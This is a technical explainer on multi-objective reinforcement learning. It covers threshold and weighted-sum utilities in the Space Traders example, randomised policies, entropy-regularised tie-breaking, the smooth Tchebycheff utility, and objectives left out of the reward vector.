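The owner wants the shortest average time among policies that succeed at least 88% of the time. The best deterministic policy goes out directly and comes back indirectly. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 time units on average, since only nine in ten ships fly the return leg.

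An agent that learns by Q-learning and applies the owner's rule in each state doesn't find this policy. On the far planet, it chooses the direct route home because that route meets the 88% threshold and is faster than the indirect one. The direct route home succeeds 90% of the time, so the overall success rates for the three outward routes are 90%, 81% and 76.5%. Only the indirect route meets the threshold, so the agent goes out indirectly and returns directly. This also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 time units.

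The right choice on the far planet depends on how many ships were lost on the way, but the state of a ship that has arrived doesn't include that information. Adding the rewards collected so far to the state doesn't help, because every arriving ship has the same success reward, zero. Vamplew and colleagues trace this explanation to earlier work on probabilistic planning, where the best plan for one branch depends on the plans for the other branches and on how likely each branch is.

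Noisy value estimates make this worse, because they cause a threshold rule to choose wrongly far more often than a weighted sum, as in the bandit test described earlier. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) trained agents on Space Traders with a learning rate of 0.01. With that setting, the estimate of a 90% success rate fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, which is as large as the margin above the threshold.

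Ding (2022) tried several repairs in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*. Redesigning the reward helped, but not reliably once the problem changed. Tracking statistics across episodes improved on the basic method but did not find the best policy in every run. Committing to a complete plan at the start is certain to find the best policy eventually, but it requires comparing every possible plan. Space Traders has only nine plans, but larger problems have far too many to compare.

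An agent that maximises a weighted sum can choose step by step without this difficulty, but it can't find the owner's policy either. For any weights, one of three other policies has a higher weighted sum: teleporting both ways, teleporting out and returning indirectly, or going indirectly both ways. A random mixture of the last two does better still. If the ship teleports out 80% of the time, goes out indirectly otherwise, and always returns indirectly, it succeeds exactly 88% of the time and takes 11.2 time units on average. Vamplew and colleagues note that such varied behaviour doesn't suit every application, so methods for finding good deterministic policies are still needed.

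### Randomised policies fill in the dents

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that mixing always works this way for average returns. When stationary policies, which depend only on the current state, may randomise, their returns form a convex set, which has no dents. Every Pareto-optimal return in the set is therefore best for some non-negative weights. Researchers had long believed that these returns formed an irregular shape.

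The reason lies in a policy's visit counts, the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. The policy's average return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. If a new policy chooses actions in each state in proportion to the average of two policies' visit counts, its average return is exactly the average of theirs.

Mixing two policies can give a different average return from averaging their action probabilities. Suppose half the ships in Space Traders teleport both ways and half take the indirect route both ways. Of every 1,000 ships, 925 reach the far planet, and 425 of those teleported there. A stationary policy with the same average return must therefore teleport on about 46% of return trips, not 50%.

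Lu and colleagues conclude that weighted sums are not the main obstacle to finding Pareto-optimal policies. The example of (0.4, 0.4) is compatible with this, because that point is Pareto-optimal only if the agent is not allowed to randomise. Their theorem concerns average returns, so it helps the commuter but not the patient.

### One preference with many optimal returns

Even a return that is best for some weights may be unattainable in practice. Lu and colleagues give an example with two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.5. Whichever action the agent takes, it is equally likely to stay in its state or move to the other. The two actions yield rewards of (1, 5) and (5, 1) in the first state, and (10, 1) and (5, 2) in the second. The returns below are for an agent that starts in the first state.

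| Reward chosen in state 1 | Reward chosen in state 2 | Return | Best when the weight on objective 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | (5, 2) | (4, 8.5) | Below 1/6 |
| (1, 5) | (10, 1) | (6.5, 8) | Between 1/6 and 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (10, 1) | (12.5, 2) | Above 1/2 |
| (5, 1) | (5, 2) | (10, 2.5) | Never |

A user might want something between the second and third rows, such as (9.5, 5). The agent can achieve this by choosing evenly at random in state 1 and always taking (10, 1) in state 2. But a weight of 0.49 on objective 1 leads to (6.5, 8), and a weight of 0.51 leads to (12.5, 2). Only a weight of exactly 0.5 makes (9.5, 5) optimal, and at that weight every return on the line between (6.5, 8) and (12.5, 2) is equally good. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value, as envelope Q-learning does, will normally get one of the two endpoints.

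If the user's utility is the equally weighted sum, this does no harm, because all the tied returns are worth 7.25. It matters to someone who adjusts the weights and expects a small change to have a small effect. It also matters for training, because the network has to learn a target that jumps by 6 on each objective at a single point.

To remove the ties, Lu and colleagues add the same bonus to every objective's reward:

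$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \alpha\, f\big(\pi(s)\big)\,(1,\dots,1).$$

Here $\pi(s)$ is the agent's distribution over actions, $f$ is a strongly concave function of it, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Lu and colleagues use entropy for $f$, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The bonus bends the straight edges of the front outwards. They prove that each preference then has a unique optimal point, that this point moves continuously with the weights, and that varying the weights covers the whole front of the modified problem.

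In the two-state example with $\alpha = 0.2$, the probability of choosing (5, 1) in state 1 rises from 12% at a weight of 0.45 to 50% at 0.5 and 88% at 0.55. With $\alpha = 1$ it rises more gradually over the same range, from 40% to 60%, but the agent also randomises in state 2, where one action is clearly better. At equal weights its return is then about (9.20, 5.06), which gives a weighted sum of 7.13 instead of 7.25. A larger bonus therefore produces worse policies, although they change more smoothly with the weights.

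Lu and colleagues built a learning algorithm on this idea and tested it on four simulated robots, with five training runs each. Its scores were higher than an envelope agent's and varied less between runs. Envelope Q-learning needs discrete actions, so they limited each joint to five settings. They also wrote an actor-critic version for continuous actions. All the test preferences were close to equal weights. An entropy bonus also makes an agent explore more, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain came from removing ties. On the one-legged hopper, the largest of four bonuses lowered the final score, as their analysis predicts.

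### Where the envelope update needs a weighted sum

Could the envelope filter simply use a different utility? The proof that the optimal values are a fixed point of the envelope operator depends on this step:

$$\omega^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[(\mathcal{H}Q)(s',\omega)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a',\,\omega'}\,\omega^\top Q(s',a',\omega')\Big].$$

The filter can choose separately in each next state because the weighted sum of the expected returns equals the expected weighted sum of the returns. This equality does not hold for utility functions in general.

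For example, let the utility be the smaller of the two numbers in the average return. An action leads with equal probability to one of two states. The available returns are (1, 0) and (0.4, 0.4) in the first state, and (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) in the second. A filter that maximises this utility in each state picks (0.4, 0.4) in both states, for a utility of 0.4. Picking (1, 0) in the first state and (0, 1) in the second gives an average of (0.5, 0.5) and a utility of 0.5.

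For a user who cares about average utility, (0.4, 0.4) would be the right choice here only if the agent has not collected any reward yet. If it has already collected (0, 1), choosing (1, 0) brings the total to (1, 1), which is better than the (0.4, 1.4) it would get by choosing (0.4, 0.4). The best action therefore depends on past rewards, which would cancel out of the comparison under a weighted sum. Storing average returns also causes the value-function interference described earlier.

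Fan and colleagues adapt Q-learning to such utilities. When their agent acts, it adds the rewards collected so far to the stored vector before computing the utility. When it learns, it leaves out the past rewards and uses the vector for the next action with the highest utility. The repeated choice between A and B is a counterexample to their claim that this update is a contraction and so converges to a unique table of values.

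Without C, and with Nash welfare as the objective, an agent that expects to play A forever stores the values (10, 0) for A and (9, 1) for B. Their Nash welfare is 0 and 3, so the agent should switch to B. If it expects to play B forever, it should switch to A for the same reason. The update therefore has no fixed point, and in exact sweeps from zero, the value of the better action ends up alternating between (5.26, 4.74) and (4.74, 5.26). Their agent may still settle if its learning rate decreases, and it achieved the highest Nash welfare in both of their simulated tasks, though the theorem as proved doesn't explain why.

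### The smooth Tchebycheff utility

In May 2026, *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* proposed replacing the weighted sum with a utility that makes the weights work as a dial. For an average return $J$, the smooth Tchebycheff utility is

$$u(J,\omega) = -\tau\log\sum_{k=1}^{m}\exp\!\left(\frac{\omega_k\,(I_k-J_k)}{\tau}\right).$$

The ideal value $I_k$ is at least as high as any attainable return on objective $k$, so $I_k - J_k$ is the shortfall on that objective. When $\tau$ is close to zero, the utility is almost exactly minus the largest weighted shortfall, so the agent tries to improve the objective with that shortfall. A larger $\tau$ makes the switch from one objective to another more gradual.

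In the earlier coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the ideal value is 1 on both objectives. If the agent plays the first policy with probability $p$, the weighted shortfalls are $w(1-p)$ and $(1-w)p$. The larger shortfall is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at $p = w$. A user who sets a weight of 0.7 on objective 1 gets the first policy 70% of the time, or 78% with $\tau = 0.1$. Under a weighted sum, the same user would always get the first policy. If the agent may not randomise, the unsmoothed utility selects (0.4, 0.4) for every weight between 0.375 and 0.625.

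The 2026 paper proves its results for finite numbers of states and actions, a starting distribution that includes every state, and policies that may randomise. If every weight is positive, exactly one average return is optimal, and it is on the Pareto front. Every return on the front is optimal for some positive weights. The optimal return changes continuously and at a bounded rate as the weights change, as long as all weights stay above some minimum $\delta$ and the ideal values are strictly higher than anything attainable.

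That bound on the rate can be very loose. In the coin-toss example with ideal values of 1.1 and $\tau = \delta = 0.1$, the constant from the proof allows the return to change 6.5 million times as fast as the weights, while the actual ratio is at most about 1.8. The theorem rules out jumps, but its constant can't be used to predict how sensitive the return will be to a user's changes in the weights.

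To find the optimal return for a preference, the method solves a series of ordinary weighted problems. At each step, it computes temporary weights from the current average return, giving more weight to objectives with large weighted shortfalls. It then improves the policy for those weights, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy. After $k$ exact steps, the loss in utility is at most a constant divided by $k$. The constant in the proof is proportional to $1/\big(\tau(1-\gamma)^4\big)$, so the guarantee weakens quickly as tasks get longer or smoothing decreases.

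These guarantees do not cover the neural-network version, which also has to estimate the ideal values from data. On eight tasks with discrete actions, that version had an average rank of 1.75 among six methods on hypervolume, compared with 4.25 for a weighted sum. On expected utility the ranks were 3.12 and 3.88, with overlapping margins of error. The larger gain on hypervolume makes sense, because returns between the corners of the front add volume but are worth no more than the best corner to a user whose utility is a weighted sum. The comparison did not include envelope Q-learning.

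The method applies its utility to the average return, so it doesn't protect the patient. It may well select the coin toss, whose return is balanced on average but not in any single run.

### Objectives missing from the reward vector

All these methods, linear or not, compute utility from the reward vector. If two policies have the same returns on the recorded objectives, no choice of weights or $u$ can rank one above the other, even if one does serious harm that nobody recorded.

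Suppose teleporting in Space Traders injures the crew, but the designers recorded only success and time. Teleporting out and returning indirectly has the value (0.85, −8.5) regardless of the injuries, and an owner who learns of them later has no weight for crew safety to raise. With a weighted sum, the owner can stop the teleporting only by putting more than 90/91 of the weight on success, which sends the ship indirectly both ways and takes 22 time units. Going out directly and returning indirectly would also spare the crew and take 14.5, but no choice of weights selects it. To weigh the injuries properly, someone has to add them to the reward vector, and the agent needs experience from which it can learn how often they occur.
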